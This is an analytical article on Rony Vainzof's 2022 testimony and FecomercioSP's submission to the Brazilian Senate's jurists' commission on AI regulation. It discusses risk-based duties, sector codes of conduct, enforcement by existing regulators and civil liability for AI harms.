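# Rony Vainzof at the Brazilian Senate's 2022 commission of jurists on AI regulation

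## The commission, its hearings and whom Vainzof spoke for

Rony Vainzof is a Brazilian lawyer who specialises in digital law. In May 2022 he presented a proposal for regulating artificial intelligence (AI) to a commission of eighteen jurists who were drafting an AI law for Brazil's Federal Senate. He was not a member of the commission, but spoke for FecomercioSP, the federation of commerce, services and tourism of the state of São Paulo, and signed the paper it submitted. He wanted stricter rules for riskier uses of AI, and he wanted each industry to write its own codes of conduct within limits set by law. The commission delivered its own draft in December 2022, which became Senate bill (*projeto de lei*, PL) 2338/2023 the following year.

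### The commission and the three bills

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, created the commission on 17 February 2022 to prepare a draft substitute, a single text to replace three AI bills already before Congress. The members held a preparatory meeting on 24 March, and the commission formally began its work at its first ordinary meeting on 30 March. In the minutes of that meeting, Senado Federal's *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the chair, Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, describes the 120 days they had been given as a very short time. In July the Senate's presidency gave them 120 more days, which moved the deadline to 7 December.

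Cueva is a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça, Brazil's highest court for non-constitutional questions of federal law. Laura Schertel Mendes, a professor of civil law at the University of Brasília, was the rapporteur, who steers the drafting and presents the text. The other sixteen members included Miriam Wimmer of the national data protection authority (ANPD), Bruno Bioni of the research association Data Privacy Brasil, and Danilo Doneda, who presided over the hearing at which Vainzof spoke and died before the final report came out. The choice of members drew immediate protest from more than fifty civil-society organisations, which wrote to the Senate's president in February 2022 to object that the list included no Black or Indigenous jurists (García and Venturini, 2024, *Participação Cidadã e Regulação da Inteligência Artificial*). Press reports from the time, cited in the same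 paper, present the public hearings partly as a response to that complaint.

Two of the three bills began in the Senate. PL 5.051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, laid down principles for the use of AI, and PL 872/2021 had similar content. Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced the third, PL 21/2020, and Deputy Luisa Canziani steered it through the Chamber of Deputies. It carried more weight because the Chamber had already passed it in September 2021. Its ten articles contained a definition of AI, principles such as non-discrimination and the mitigation of bias, guidelines for public authorities, a preference for leaving oversight to existing sector bodies, and a rule that liability should normally depend on fault. Contributors from the law school FGV Direito SP asked the commission to strike the word "recommendation" from the principle on bias, arguing that it weakened the principle.

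The main complaint against PL 21/2020 was that nobody could enforce it. At the hearing of 13 May, Raquel Lima Saraiva of IP.rec, a law and technology institute in Recife, objected that the bill set no consequences or sanctions, apart from a liability rule that she thought reckless (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022). She said a new supervisory authority would make no sense under such a law, because the law contained no duties for it to check and no penalties for it to apply. Paulo Rená, a researcher at the institute IRIS, also objected that the bill provided no method of oversight, such as an impact assessment.

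The commission wrote in its final report, Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), that most speakers wanted provisions more concrete than a declaration of principles. A footnote to that sentence names twelve people, all from universities or civil-society groups, and a second footnote names four who preferred to keep the law general. The majority is therefore only among those who addressed the question, who were far fewer than all the speakers. Among these four, Caitlin Mulholland, a civil-law professor in Rio de Janeiro, thought it was too early to go beyond principles because the debate had not matured. Andriei Gutierrez of camara-e.net, an association of digital businesses, told the commission that the Chamber's bill was a good model to start from and improve.

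Critics also objected to how quickly the Chamber handled PL 21/2020. The Chamber used an urgency procedure that let it skip ordinary formalities, and it held three public hearings. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of digital-rights groups that includes IP.rec, compared the few months this took with the four years Brazil had spent debating its basic internet law.

### The laws that served as models

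That internet law is the Marco Civil da Internet (Law 12.965 of 2014), which sets out the rights and duties of internet users and operators and guidelines for what the state may do online. Its reputation in Brazil is due as much to how it was made as to its content. The Ministry of Justice opened an online consultation in 2009. The first stage drew more than 800 comments, and in the second anyone could comment on the draft article by article for 45 days. García and Venturini caution that only 27% of Brazilian households had internet access in 2010.

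The second model was the Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais, or LGPD (Law 13.709 of 2018), Brazil's general data protection law. It governs how companies and public bodies may use personal data, and the ANPD enforces it. Many of the people who debated AI in 2022 had debated the LGPD a few years earlier. The commission's final report named both laws as examples of open, participatory drafting.

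It was less clear whether the two earlier laws were good models for the content of an AI law. Doneda warned at the meeting of 30 March that the concepts and tools behind those laws were settled by the time Brazil adopted them, while those of AI were not. Gutierrez argued that privacy is a fundamental right and AI is a technology, so a scheme that had worked for privacy might not suit AI.

The European Commission had proposed an Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, and it was still a draft when the Brazilian hearings took place. The proposal sorted uses of AI by the harm they could do. It would ban a few practices, impose heavy duties on high-risk uses, and impose hardly any on uses with minimal risk. Cueva brought it up at the meeting of 30 March and gave examples of the practices it would treat most strictly: subliminal techniques, the exploitation of people's age or disability, and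 some kinds of biometric identification. FecomercioSP drew on the same proposal for the idea of treating low-risk and high-risk uses differently and for a broad definition of AI that each sector could later make more precise.

### How the commission took evidence

The commission held twelve panels on 28 and 29 April and 12 and 13 May 2022. More than fifty speakers gave over thirty hours of testimony on subjects including the definition of AI, bias, copyright and civil liability. An international seminar followed on 9 and 10 June, and the commission accepted written contributions until 10 June. It also had the Senate's legislative consultants survey the authorities that deal with AI in 31 member countries of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Their study came to more than 600 pages.

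The commission counted 102 written documents, which represent a smaller number of separate voices. In the annex that lists them, the Senado Federal marks two as duplicates and a third as a partial duplicate, and a few organisations appear more than once. FecomercioSP, for example, sent its own paper, number 20, and signed number 55 with seventeen other business associations.

Juan Manuel García and Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales, a Latin American digital-rights organisation, later classified the commission's speakers and written contributions by sector. They took the speakers' names from the Senate's web page on the hearings and the contributions from the annex to the final report, and used the sector labels that Senate staff had applied to the written documents. A speaker with two affiliations could count under both, so the 61 panellists produced 63 entries. García and Venturini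 report 103 written contributions, one more than the commission did, and 105 entries for them.

| Sector | Hearings: entries | Share | Written contributions: entries | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academia | 26 | 41.27% | 13 | 12.38% |
| Private sector | 19 | 30.16% | 37 | 35.24% |
| Civil society | 13 | 20.63% | 19 | 18.10% |
| Government | 5 | 7.94% | 6 | 5.71% |
| Individuals | – | – | 30 | 28.57% |

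The two columns differ because the commission chose whom to invite to the hearings, and favoured academics, most of them lawyers, while anybody could send a document. Business had the most entries among these documents, nearly twice as many as civil society. In a second classification, which separates companies from the associations that represent them, associations sent 32 of the 37 private-sector contributions. FecomercioSP is an association of this kind. Trade unions and other workers' groups sent nothing, with the possible exception of an association of Black women jurists. Of the 50 Brazilian institutions at the hearings whose location the researchers could identify, 20 were based in São Paulo.

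García and Venturini conclude that civil society was clearly under-represented, and they attribute this largely to differences in money and staff. The counts support the claim of under-representation better for the documents than for the hearings, where academia and civil society together had twice as many entries as business. The researchers admit that their explanation is an assumption, since they had no figures on what anyone spent. They also could not test the commission's claim of racial and gender diversity, because the Senate had published no data on it.

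The labels are also imprecise. The law firm Peck Advogados sent the same document twice, and Senate staff filed one copy under "individual" and the other under "private sector". Many of the others filed under "individual" also belonged to institutions.

Venturini herself spoke on Panel 7, on bias and discrimination, on 12 May, and the commission cites her among twelve people who wanted more than principles. Anyone can check her and García's counts against the public lists, so her participation hardly affects the numbers, but it does give her a stake in the conclusion that groups like her own had too small a share.

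### Vainzof and FecomercioSP

Vainzof listed his affiliations in a footnote to FecomercioSP's *Contribuição à Comissão de Juristas do Senado Federal* (2022), which he signed as the federation's consultant. He advised FecomercioSP on data protection and was a partner in the law firm Opice Blum, Bruno e Vainzof. He was also a director in the defence and security department of FIESP, the São Paulo state federation of industries, where he coordinated a working group on cyber security. The footnote also mentions his teaching, including a postgraduate course in digital law, and books he had coordinated, one of them on AI. FIESP sent the commission its own contribution.

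Vainzof came to the commission as an expert with a client, FecomercioSP. According to the covering letter, he wrote the paper at the federation's request and allowed its reproduction only in defence of the federation's interests. The official minutes of the hearing, Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), list his affiliation as "Fecomercio".

The same minutes list another witness, Ricardo Campos, under both the University of Frankfurt and Vainzof's law firm, Opice Blum, Bruno Vainzof Advogados. Campos spoke on Panel 12 that afternoon, and the commission's final report describes him as a partner in the firm. The two men took different positions. Campos questioned whether Brazil needed to regulate AI and said that it did not have to be the first country to do so, while Vainzof accepted a general law and argued about its design. Witnesses from outside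 business had similar ties. Rafael Zanatta, who spoke just before Vainzof, told the hearing that he ran Data Privacy Brasil's research association together with Bioni, a member of the commission, and two of the association's staff helped Bioni's working group with research.

FecomercioSP is a non-profit employers' body that says its mission is to represent and develop trade, services and tourism in São Paulo. It lists the free market and innovation among its values. Citing a 2021 survey for IBM, Vainzof wrote that at least 40% of Brazilian companies already used AI. The federation's members were interested in AI for practical uses, which the paper describes at some length: software to help shops decide when to reorder stock and how to fill their shelves, route planning for deliveries, customer service chatbots, advertising based on a customer's profile, and systems that predict what price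 to charge and when to offer a discount. Most of these uses look harmless compared with surgery or policing, so a law with requirements proportionate to risk would probably impose little on most shops. The risk of personalised prices and advertising is harder to judge. Either way, the federation had a commercial reason to favour the risk-based approach, though this has no bearing on whether the approach is sound.

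FecomercioSP had taken its position before the commission existed. In 2021, while PL 21/2020 was still in the Chamber, it sent Canziani a list of improvements. It asked for incentives for innovation and scientific research, ethical standards for safe and trustworthy AI, and regulatory sandboxes, where small firms could test new products under supervision. Because AI changes quickly and its uses vary so much, it also wanted each sector to produce whatever regulation was needed to weigh its own risks. That October, it held a seminar on AI and competitiveness.

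Vainzof's paper to the commission is dated 4 May 2022, and FecomercioSP sent it on 6 May. On 13 May he spoke on Panel 11, which dealt with enforcement and the question of a regulator. Each of the six speakers had twelve minutes, and Vainzof also replied to questions from the commission. He had submitted his paper and spoken before the members divided into working groups and began to draft on 18 May, more than three weeks before the deadline for written contributions.

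## Risk levels, governance duties and sector codes

The written and spoken versions of Vainzof's proposal differ. FecomercioSP's paper contains the list of legal duties, the distinction between mandatory and voluntary rules, and the case against bans. His speech, recorded in the Senado Federal transcript of the hearing, gives the real-world cases and explains more fully how industry codes would work. He discussed how regulators should deal with firms that behave well or badly only in the speech.

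### The risk scale

Vainzof told the hearing that the law should work in graded levels, with safeguards in proportion to the risk of each application of AI. He named six applications to show how widely the risk varies: a customer-service chatbot, face recognition that confirms a customer's identity, a credit score, robot-assisted surgery, self-driving cars, and AI in critical infrastructure.

Vainzof did not assign a level to any of them. The chatbot clearly belongs near the bottom and surgery near the top, but the credit score is harder to place. A wrong score causes no physical injury, but it can prevent a person from borrowing, so its level depends on how much weight lost opportunities get relative to bodily harm. He said the level should come from a "sectoral and case-by-case" approach.

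In the paper he gave another reason for a sector-by-sector approach: different sectors need different things from a system. Medical AI needs high precision and accuracy because its results directly affect physical health. Credit scoring needs explainability, meaning that someone can say why the system reached its result, and he was willing to give up some accuracy for it. He slightly overstates the contrast, since doctors also want reasons for a diagnosis, and an inaccurate credit score, even if it is easy to explain, still leads lenders to turn away people who would have repaid. The contrast does support his narrower point that one technical standard would suit neither field well.

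Neither text contains a test for sorting uses into risk levels. Caitlin Mulholland, who spoke on civil liability that same morning, proposed judging how likely the harm is and how serious it would be, including how many people it could reach. She would treat an unknown risk as high, or even as grounds for prohibition. Vainzof drew nearly the opposite lesson from uncertainty, writing that legislators probably could not eliminate it and that the organisations responsible for AI systems should therefore help control it. He cited the European proposal for his scale, which ran from very low to high risk and left out the practices the proposal would ban.

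### Seven duties for high-risk systems

The paper has seven minimum measures, which Vainzof wanted the law to make mandatory for high-risk systems:

1. Analyse the system's impacts and map the risks of both intended and unintended uses, with measures to reduce them.
2. Manage the data for training, testing and validation, so as to control and prevent discriminatory bias.
3. Document how the system works and the decisions behind its construction, deployment and use.
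4. Record events automatically while the system operates.
5. Be transparent in the use of systems that interact with people.
6. Be transparent about how to interpret automated decisions and results.
7. Run safety tests to ensure adequate precision, coverage, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Good market practice would apply instead to low- and medium-risk systems. Vainzof suggested quality seals, which would give a firm a commercial reason to meet a standard the law did not require. He also recommended certification and pointed to documentation that parts of the industry already produced voluntarily, such as *Datasheets for Datasets*, a standard form for describing the data behind a model.

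In the speech, he grouped this kind of work under accountability, meaning an organisation's duty to assess its risks, act on them and be able to show that it did. He wanted the duties to be flexible so that each organisation could use its own assessment process to fit them to its risks.

This went well beyond PL 21/2020. In his reply, Vainzof told the commission that the bill lacked minimum governance guarantees. He had written in the paper that a law made only of principles does not ensure adequate risk assessment. On that point he agreed with the bill's civil-society critics.

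All seven duties fall on the organisation behind the system, however, and none gives the people it affects any power, such as a right to contest a decision or have a human review it. Earlier on the same panel, Raquel Lima Saraiva had criticised PL 21/2020 for failing to define a right to human intervention. The seven duties also do not require anyone outside the organisation to examine the system. Certification could involve an outside examiner, but Vainzof recommended it separately from the seven mandatory measures.

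### From the legal minimum to sector codes

Vainzof described his approach as co-regulation, in which the state shares rule-making with the sectors it regulates. He favoured a form called regulated self-regulation. The law would set minimum duties, and industry bodies would turn them into codes of conduct for their sectors. Public authorities could then recognise the codes.

Courts could also use the codes. Vainzof said that the legal minimum should help define the duty of care, both for firms trying to comply and for judges. In a dispute over a credit model, a judge could compare the lender's conduct with the banking code instead of working out from scratch what a careful lender does. The paper ties this to fault-based liability.

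He borrowed his approach to supervision from European data protection law, under which a code can have its own monitoring body. In his scheme, the existing sector regulators would become "metaregulators", which would check whether the codes and monitoring bodies worked and leave much of the daily checking of firms to those bodies. This could save regulators a great deal of work, provided the monitoring bodies were willing to act against firms in their own industry.

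The paper raises a more serious difficulty because Vainzof wrote in it that the sector codes could define which activities count as high-risk. Since only high-risk systems would carry the mandatory duties, an industry body could decide how many of its own members had to meet them. An authority could refuse to recognise a code that classed too few activities as high-risk, but he presented recognition as a possible later step, not a condition. His speech contains a safer version, in which the law sets general requirements, chiefly for high-risk uses, and sector regulators apply them in context. He never said which version should prevail. Andriei Gutierrez, who also spoke for business on the panel, wanted an intergovernmental committee to set the risk categories and sector agencies to apply them, which would leave that decision to public bodies.

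### The five cases

Vainzof told the hearing about five systems that had gone wrong and said governance requirements could certainly have helped to reduce the bias. His accounts are mostly accurate, but several cases support his scheme less than he suggested.

COMPAS is a system used in the United States to estimate whether a person will commit another crime. Vainzof said, without giving figures, that some of its data, such as address, schooling, and arrests rather than convictions, could introduce indirect bias against Black people. The example fits his second duty, because the choice of data can disadvantage a group even if nobody enters race as a variable. His proposal for sector codes is harder to apply here, because criminal justice has no trade association to write one.

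His second case was a recruitment tool that penalised women. He did not name the company, but the details match Amazon's experimental system, which Dastin (2018) described in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, citing five people familiar with the project. The tool gave applicants one to five stars. It searched for patterns in ten years of CVs, most of them from men, according to Recruiter's *Amazon abandons AI recruiting tool as it discriminated against women* (2018). Amazon discovered the problem in 2015 and edited the tool to treat terms related to women as neutral. By early 2017 it had abandoned the tool because it could not be sure it would not discriminate in other ways, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*.

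Of the five cases, the Amazon case best supports Vainzof's position, because the company examined its own system, found the bias and stopped. It also shows the limits of managing data, since the correction did not give Amazon enough confidence to continue. The public learned of the case only in 2018, from people who spoke to a reporter, and none of the seven duties clearly requires a firm to publish such a finding.

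Vainzof said that a passport system in New Zealand rejected photographs of some people of Asian descent because it registered their eyes as closed, and he blamed a lack of such faces in the training data. The press reports concern one man, Richard Lee, a 22-year-old engineering student. Officials called the rejection a computer error and denied discrimination, according to Rappler's *'Racist' robot rejects Asian-face passport photo* (2016). Lee said that the passport office mentioned shadowing when he rang (news.com.au's *NZ government accused of racism* (2016)). He eventually got his passport. Reuters reported that the online system rejected up to 20% of photographs. Vainzof's explanation is plausible, but one rejection cannot establish it. Finding out would have required testing error rates for different groups, which his second and seventh duties could cover.

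The Italian case was Foodinho, a delivery company in the Glovo group. Vainzof said that its riders could not contest automated decisions, including decisions that shut some of them out of work. Euronews (2021) reported the same finding and said that the company had 150 days to make changes. *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l*, published by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, confirms his account except for the fine, which was €2.6 million, not €2.5 million. He may have confused it with the €2.5 million fine that the Garante gave Deliveroo a few weeks later, according to Compliance Week. The Garante also found that Foodinho had not carried out an impact assessment, which is the first of Vainzof's duties. However, his list would not have given riders a way to challenge decisions, and the lack of one was their main grievance.

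The last case involved Hungary's Budapest Bank, which used AI to guess customers' emotions from their voices. The European Data Protection Board's page *Data protection issues arising in connection with the use of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) contains the Hungarian authority's summary. Every night, the bank's software analysed the day's customer-service calls and ranked callers by how likely they were to be dissatisfied or angry. Staff then chose whom to call back. The bank did not tell customers about the analysis or give them a way to object, and the authority fined it about €650,000.

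Vainzof rightly presented this as a problem of transparency and the missing right to object, more than of bias. But the bank had done an impact assessment, which confirmed a high risk to fundamental rights. According to the EDPB page, the assessment did not actually reduce that risk, and its safeguards existed "only on paper". A firm can therefore complete an impact assessment, the central step of accountability, and ignore the result until an authority investigates. The use was also ordinary customer service, like the chatbot at the bottom of Vainzof's risk range. This supports his case-by-case approach and counts against assuming that everyday uses by shops and banks are safe.

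The Italian and Hungarian authorities both acted under data protection law. Vainzof may have expected Brazil's data protection law, the LGPD, to cover similar cases, which would explain why his list omits rights to contest and object.

### Duties in advance, but no bans

Vainzof gave three reasons for a light general regime. Most uses of AI, he said, carry a low or medium risk of harming people, their fundamental rights or the environment. Persuasion and self-regulation usually cost less than policing and create less of the distrust that comes with surveillance. He argued in the paper that bans on particular applications, or a "command and control" approach of direct orders backed by penalties, would lack social acceptance, harm the economy and undermine many future benefits.

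Vainzof did not say how many uses fall into each risk level, and he gave no evidence on the cost of persuasion. Even if most uses are low-risk, that only justifies sparing those uses from heavy duties. It doesn't show how strict the law should be with the rest, since a small share of uses could cause most of the harm.

Gutierrez made a better case against bans by citing aircraft, which have long flown largely by automation. Because a failure could kill people on board and on the ground, a pilot and co-pilot must supervise the system in real time. This extreme safeguard allows a very dangerous use to continue.

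Near the end of his speech, Vainzof also said that regulation should avoid advance interventions that could limit or inhibit AI. Taken literally, this conflicts with his own list, because a firm has to analyse impacts, manage training data and run safety tests largely before it releases a system. The most sensible reading is that he accepted duties about how to build and check a system but objected to rules that forbid one outright. The paper supports this reading, since he rejected bans in it and demanded the seven duties a page or two later.

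Some of the conflict remains, because Vainzof did not say what should happen when a firm's own analysis finds a risk that no safeguard can reduce enough. Amazon withdrew its tool in that situation, but another company might not. Estela Aranha, a member of the commission, asked the panel how responsive regulation would deal with products that should not be on the market, and Vainzof's reply did not address the question.

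In that reply, he agreed with Gutierrez on the difference between AI and privacy, and said that an AI law should resemble the Marco Civil more than the LGPD. But the duties he proposed, which include impact assessments, records and security measures, are standard parts of data protection law. The Garante found Foodinho in breach on all three.

### Zanatta's objections

Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, who spoke before Vainzof, made the panel's most direct challenge to self-regulation. He argued that codes of conduct cannot be relied on for much in a field like AI. He did not want a return to command and control either, and called the picture of a state simply giving orders to firms short-sighted.

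Zanatta took part of the argument from Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute. Medicine has an organised profession and a long history of duties towards patients, which give its ethical principles some force. AI developers have nothing comparable, so Zanatta called a code for them a kind of crutch. Vainzof's scheme partly addressed this objection, because its codes would rest on legal duties and belong to the sectors that use AI, some of which, like medicine, already have strong professional institutions. He had also cited ethical codes from two computing associations in the paper. But a published code does not create the relationship that a doctor has with a patient, and a company that sells the same model to many sectors might not feel bound by the professional culture of any of them.

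Zanatta also warned that industry was trying to turn a legal debate into one about abstract ethical principles, which would weaken any resulting rules. Vainzof's insistence on binding duties answers this objection for the law itself, but not for the codes, where industry bodies would fill in the detail and perhaps decide what counts as high-risk. Zanatta wanted tests that involve the groups a system may affect, and review by independent experts. Vainzof asked that developers work with people from law and the humanities so that ethical concerns would enter the design from the start, but he gave affected groups no part in writing the codes.

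Vainzof and Paloma Mendes, who spoke after him, differed most sharply on responsive regulation, a theory in which enforcement starts with persuasion and moves up to sanctions depending on how the regulated firm behaves. Mendes described it as a pyramid in which cooperative firms stay at the base, largely regulating themselves, and firms that repeatedly break the rules face increasingly coercive measures. Vainzof had described mainly the base. He said the rules would remain in force, but regulators should first try to solve a problem by talking to the firm and seek to understand its reasons.

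Zanatta returned to this point when the panel answered questions, saying that responsive regulation was never deregulation and always includes the capacity to punish. In his speech he had also warned that responsive regulation is hard to operate in countries like Brazil, where corporate lobbying is strong and the civil-society groups that should put pressure on firms and regulators are often short of money.

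The later history of Foodinho supports his view on punishment. A Milan court annulled the €2.6 million fine in 2022 because it exceeded 4% of the company's turnover. Italy's highest court sent the case back in September 2023, holding that the percentage limit applies only where it exceeds the fixed limit of €20 million (Resta, 2023, *Sanzioni privacy e poteri del giudice*). In November 2024 the authority fined the company again, by €5 million, over the data of more than 35,000 couriers. Eurofound (2024) describes the earlier breaches as similar and says that several problematic practices had continued. If an order and a contested fine did not change the company's conduct, a conversation alone probably would not have changed it either.

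Vainzof spoke directly after Zanatta in the round of replies and did not dispute the need for sanctions. He said Brazil should use the penalties already available in each sector and leave compensation to the courts. Under this approach, if a firm failed to keep the automatic records that the new law required, and its sector's rules had no penalty for that, a regulator would have no sanction to impose when persuasion failed.

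## Who would enforce the rules and who would pay for harm

### Existing regulators and a council

Vainzof wanted existing regulators, rather than a new AI agency, to enforce Brazil's AI law. He told the hearing that they would write and apply the detailed rules more effectively because each had authority over its own field. In the Senado Federal transcript, he names seven: the data protection authority (ANPD), the national consumer secretariat, the competition authority (Cade), the central bank, the health agencies Anvisa and ANS, and the Federal Council of Medicine. The central bank would presumably oversee credit-scoring models, and Anvisa would oversee diagnostic software.

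He also proposed a council to keep the regulators consistent. Its members would come from the regulators, business, academia and civil society. It could sit under the Ministry of Science, Technology and Innovation, which already handled AI policy for the federal government. The functions he listed were all advisory: the council would help produce guidance, encourage the authorities to cooperate, and collect and share technical knowledge.

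Most of the panel also preferred existing bodies. Fernando Filgueiras, a professor at the Federal University of Minas Gerais, compared a law on AI itself to regulating the screwdriver in a car factory instead of the car. He wanted Cade to deal with algorithms that collude on prices and the Ministry of Justice to deal with AI in policing. Andriei Gutierrez wanted regulation to be decentralised, sectoral and specialised. Even Raquel Lima Saraiva, who had attacked the Chamber's bill for its lack of sanctions, saw no need for another authority. She thought the courts could handle breaches and doubted that a new body would get enough money.

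But the councils these three had in mind would do more than Vainzof's, which was the lightest arrangement anyone on the panel described. Filgueiras wanted a council or national authority to define the requirements for impact assessments. Gutierrez's intergovernmental committee would have powers set out in law. It would set the risk categories and might also guide the size of penalties. Saraiva thought a council might centralise supervision, provided that government, business, civil society and academia were equally represented.

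Paloma Mendes was the only speaker who clearly asked for a new regulator. She wanted an independent body, with members from several sectors and disciplines, to work with existing agencies in supervising AI and the related penalties. Both she and Vainzof praised the ANPD for working well with other authorities. That example supports her argument better than his, because the ANPD is a specialised authority that applies one law across every sector.

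The federation later moved a little towards coordination. In *Marco regulatório da IA no Brasil* (2023), a list of ten points that Vainzof supported as technical adviser, FecomercioSP asked for a central government body to align terminology, standards and sector codes, and for a separate advisory body that would include business and civil society. It still opposed a new agency, arguing that creating one without being sure of the need would be fiscally irresponsible when the ANPD still lacked the resources for its own work. The warning is fair, but the same shortage would affect the ANPD if it had to take on AI as well.

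### A tool or a right

Vainzof preferred a light structure, and the Marco Civil over the LGPD as a model, partly because he, like Gutierrez, saw privacy as a right and AI as a tool. The reasoning seems to be that a right needs the same protection everywhere, while a tool's effects depend on who uses it and for what.

Gutierrez gave the best support for this view. He said that companies use AI to look for oil in deep water, and that farmers can use it to decide whether to pick a tomato. Neither use needs personal data, so duties modelled on the LGPD would suit them badly.

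But using a tool can still violate rights, and Vainzof himself listed violations of fundamental rights among the harms AI could cause. The LGPD also covers something done in almost every sector, the processing of personal data, yet Brazil created a central authority to enforce it. His distinction is a good reason to write different rules for different uses, but it doesn't settle who should enforce them.

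Fabricio da Mota Alves, the commission member who moderated the panel, made a more practical objection after Vainzof's final remarks. He called the Marco Civil a spectacular law with a faulty system of penalties. Article 12 contains sanctions, but the law names no body to apply them. The courts had started applying them on their own, while the executive had never decided whether it should. Mota Alves wanted Congress to choose the enforcer when it wrote the AI law, so that judges would not become the regulator.

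### Questions from the commission

Seven members of the commission asked the panel questions, and each speaker had three minutes to answer them all. Vainzof answered some directly and did not address others.

Frederico Quadros D'Almeida asked whether a regulator might put its sector's interests above the public's. A health regulator, for instance, might tolerate too much intrusion into patients' privacy because the data would improve medical AI. Vainzof replied that minimum duties in the law and guidelines from the council would address this. The duties would help more than the guidelines, because a regulator could not lawfully waive the duties but could ignore the guidelines. One of the bodies he had named, the Federal Council of Medicine, consists of doctors. Gutierrez conceded that business has more influence over some agencies than others and that those agencies might set standards too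 low. Mendes agreed and gave this risk as a reason for a separate regulator.

Bruno Bioni asked whether decentralised regulation could coexist with a new authority and, if so, how the law should divide their powers. Vainzof said that he did not advocate a central authority, but that a law creating one could still decentralise through regulated self-regulation. This was a real concession. Industry bodies could write codes under either a central authority or sector regulators, so his scheme did not depend on which the law chose.

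He did not say how to divide the powers. Data Privacy Brasil's *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338* (2025), a legal opinion that Bioni's organisation requested, sets out one division for the later bill. The coordinating authority would issue general rules on AI and regulate fully only where no sector authority exists.

On sanctions, Mota Alves asked what a regulator would inspect, how precisely the law should define offences, and whether a bill from Congress could create an authority at all. Vainzof answered that Brazil should use existing sector penalties and leave compensation to the courts, but his answer dealt only with the penalties. In 2023 FecomercioSP gave a reason for relying on existing penalties, arguing that new ones would punish firms twice for the same act. The LGPD, for example, already prohibits discrimination, and the ANPD can punish it. But Congress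 could rule out double punishment in a single clause, and the problem does not arise when a firm breaks a duty that no earlier law imposes. As for creating an authority, the executive has since drafted its own bill for a national AI regulation system, which Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) expected the Chamber to consider alongside PL 2338.

Clara Iglesias Keller pointed out that councils in Brazilian government traditionally advise on policy rather than carry it out. She asked how useful one would be if the commission wanted strong enforcement, and Vainzof did not answer. His proposed council would be advisory, so enforcement would depend entirely on the sector regulators. He also did not answer Victor Marcel Pinheiro's question about using certification in the governance system, although he had recommended certification in the paper.

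Estela Aranha asked who would protect people in sectors without a regulator, and doubted that the existing agencies had the expertise to oversee AI. Vainzof did not address this in his reply, and she returned to it at the end of the panel. She said that only ten sectors of the Brazilian economy had regulatory agencies, and that these agencies covered almost no consumer transactions outside infrastructure.

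Her objection applies directly to the shops that FecomercioSP represents, most of which have no sector regulator. Vainzof's list partly answers it, because the consumer secretariat, Cade and the ANPD work across sectors, but each enforces its own legislation. Unless Congress gave one of them the job, nobody would check whether a retailer had done the impact assessment required by the AI law. The Senate's December 2024 text fills this gap by giving the national system full powers over activities without a sector regulator, as Brasil de Fato reported. An article of the commission's own draft, quoted by Fabro Steibel, had made one authority the "central body" for applying the law.

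### Three liability rules and a refused loan

Vainzof made his case on compensation almost entirely in FecomercioSP's paper, where he asked for fault-based liability as the general rule. The choice of rule matters a great deal when, for example, someone is refused a loan.

Suppose a bank's scoring system gives too much weight to a woman's postcode and rejects her for a loan she would have repaid. She borrows elsewhere and pays R$5,000 more in interest.

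| Rule | What she must prove | How the bank avoids paying |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | Her loss, that the system's error caused it, and that the bank was negligent | She fails to prove any of these, including negligence |
| Presumed fault | Her loss and its cause | It proves that it took proper care |
| Strict liability | Her loss and its cause | It shows that something else caused the loss |

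If the bank tested properly for postcode bias and still missed it, she bears the R$5,000 under fault-based liability and presumed fault, but the bank pays under strict liability. If the bank kept no record of tests, she will probably lose under fault-based liability, because she cannot show what the bank failed to do. She wins under presumed fault, because the bank would have to prove that it tested properly and has no records to prove it with.

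If the law classed the system as high-risk, the documentation and logs that Vainzof wanted would help her somewhat, but he did not propose requiring the bank to show them to her. Having followed its sector's code of conduct would count in the bank's favour.

Even under strict liability, she would still have to show that the error led to the refusal. Two speakers on Panel 10, Caitlin Mulholland and Gisela Sampaio, a law professor and practising lawyer in Rio de Janeiro, expected causation to be harder to prove than harm. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, gives the example of a credit system that systematically refuses people of a certain ethnic origin. The combined effect is serious, but it is hard to attribute to anyone in an individual case. Nelson Rosenvald of Iberc, an institute for the study of civil liability,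 recommended collective actions for problems of proof like this. He cited one that prosecutors in Rio had brought against a company over prices and access that varied with a customer's location.

In practice, the woman could probably rely on Brazil's Consumer Defence Code, which already makes suppliers strictly liable for defective products and services. Mulholland noted that PL 21/2020 left the Code in place for consumer cases. Vainzof did not say in the paper whether his general rule would do the same. Whether the Code would still apply is the most important liability question for shops, since they sell mostly to consumers.

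### The case for fault-based liability

Panel 10 discussed liability earlier on the morning Vainzof spoke. All four speakers rejected PL 21/2020's preference for fault-based liability. They were responding to the bill, not Vainzof's paper, but most of their reasons also apply to his version.

Anderson Schreiber, a law professor at the State University of Rio de Janeiro, said that Brazilian law, if anything, favoured strict liability. Article 927 of the Civil Code imposes it on activities that create more than ordinary risk, and the Consumer Defence Code imposes it on most suppliers. Sampaio was sure that Brazilian courts now heard more strict-liability cases than fault-based ones. A general fault rule for AI could therefore have taken away protection that victims already had.

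Vainzof wrote that because uses of AI differ so much, liability should match the level of risk and cannot follow one fixed, strict rule. Schreiber agreed that a single regime would be a mistake and compared it to having one rule for every technique in medicine. But the variety of uses is as much a reason to reject a general fault rule as a general strict one. Vainzof could reply that a fault rule adjusts to risk, since a judge would expect more care from the maker of a surgical robot than from the owner of a chatbot. That is true, but it doesn't help a victim who cannot find out how much care the maker took.

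Existing law makes finer distinctions. Sampaio gave the example of a doctor who follows advice from a medical app. The doctor would probably be liable only for fault, because the Consumer Defence Code makes an exception for independent professionals. If Sampaio had to choose a single rule for the companies that build and supply such systems, she would choose strict liability.

Vainzof maintained that most AI applications carry low or medium risk. If so, strict liability should cost the firms behind them little, because they would pay only when their systems caused harm.

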